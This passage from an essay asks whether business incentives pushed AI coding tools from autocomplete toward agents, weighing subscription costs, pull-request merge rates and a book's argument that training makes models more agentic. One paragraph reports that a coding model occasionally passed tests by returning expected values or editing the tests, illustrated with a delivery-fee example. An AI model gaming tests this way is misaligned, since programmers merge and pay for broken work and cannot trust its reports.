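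Jellyfish expects these reviews to lead to increases, not the cuts that should follow if agents were only convenient. It analysed 37 million pull requests from more than 1,000 companies and found that teams which had built AI deeply into their work shipped substantially more software at lower cost. But Jellyfish sells tools for measuring engineering teams, and well-run teams may both ship more and adopt AI more thoroughly.

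### Did business drive the move to agents?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued against tool AI in 2012, returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from the book's online supplement, argues that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic for business reasons, since users want agents and investors are excited about them. The page cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. It also cites similar announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google.

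The announcements came before most programmers had used an agent. They show what the companies hoped to sell but give little evidence of why users would want it. Demand includes both programmers who are tired of copying error messages and programmers who can now finish a port in 11 days.

The page also makes a stronger claim, that companies could not keep their models as docile tools even if they wanted to, because a model would become more driven and behave more like an agent as training made it more effective. Coding products support only part of this. A company can still choose whether a model gets to act, since the same model can answer in a chat window or plan without editing anything, but sales figures can't show whether the model has goals of its own.

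The strongest case that commercial incentives drove the switch is that they shaped what companies chose to develop. Autocomplete sold for $10 a month, while agents sell for ten or twenty times as much and use many more billable tokens. Companies therefore had good reason to train their models inside agent loops and redesign their editors around agents, and much less reason to perfect an adviser that reads the whole project, suggests the most informative test and leaves the rest to the programmer. Programmers, often at their employer's expense, were then choosing between a product that had received most of the investment and one that had received little. They could have preferred agents even if an equally polished adviser would have delivered nearly the same gain.

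Subscriptions are fairly weak evidence for the usual reply that customers pay because the work gets done. Suppose an engineer costs her employer $75 an hour and works 160 hours a month. A $200 plan then pays for itself if it saves 2.7 hours, or 1.7% of her time. Buying the plan shows that the employer expects to save at least that much, which is far less than the gains in most of the studies. A company that spends a junior developer's salary on one user's tokens must expect a much larger benefit, unless it hasn't checked how much it is spending.

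Merged pull requests are better evidence, because somebody has accepted the work. Amplifying found that people merged 64.6% of the public pull requests Cursor's agents opened over eight weeks in summer 2026, and 72.7% for the eight weeks from 24 August. So customers use most of what these agents produce, though they discard more than a quarter.

Work that a programmer accepts may only look finished. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model released with Claude Code. According to that documentation, the model occasionally passed tests in agentic coding by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests. In the shop example, such an agent might make delivery free for the test order of exactly 50 euros without correcting the delivery rule. The programmer would merge the change, pay for it, and learn of the error only when a customer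 complained.

The timing of the switch is a better argument against the commercial explanation. Sellers had the same reasons to promote agents throughout 2025, yet Cursor's users mostly kept using Tab after the agent became the default, and Karpathy dismissed agents until the end of the year. Commercial incentives can explain why companies sold agents, but not why many programmers waited for better models before using them. However, the timing doesn't show that programmers would prefer agents to the neglected adviser, because better models would have improved the adviser's suggestions too, and no company has let programmers choose between the two on equal terms.

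Charging by use may come closest to offering that choice. If the shop's programmer pays for each task herself, she can let an agent fix the delivery bug, or she can spend less by asking the same model for advice and making the two corrections by hand. If many programmers go back to advice for jobs of that size, they had probably been paying for convenience, at least on small tasks. If they keep using agents and accept the higher bill, they may have found that the agent also catches the second mistake, or they may think it is worth a few dollars not to spend an hour copying error messages.
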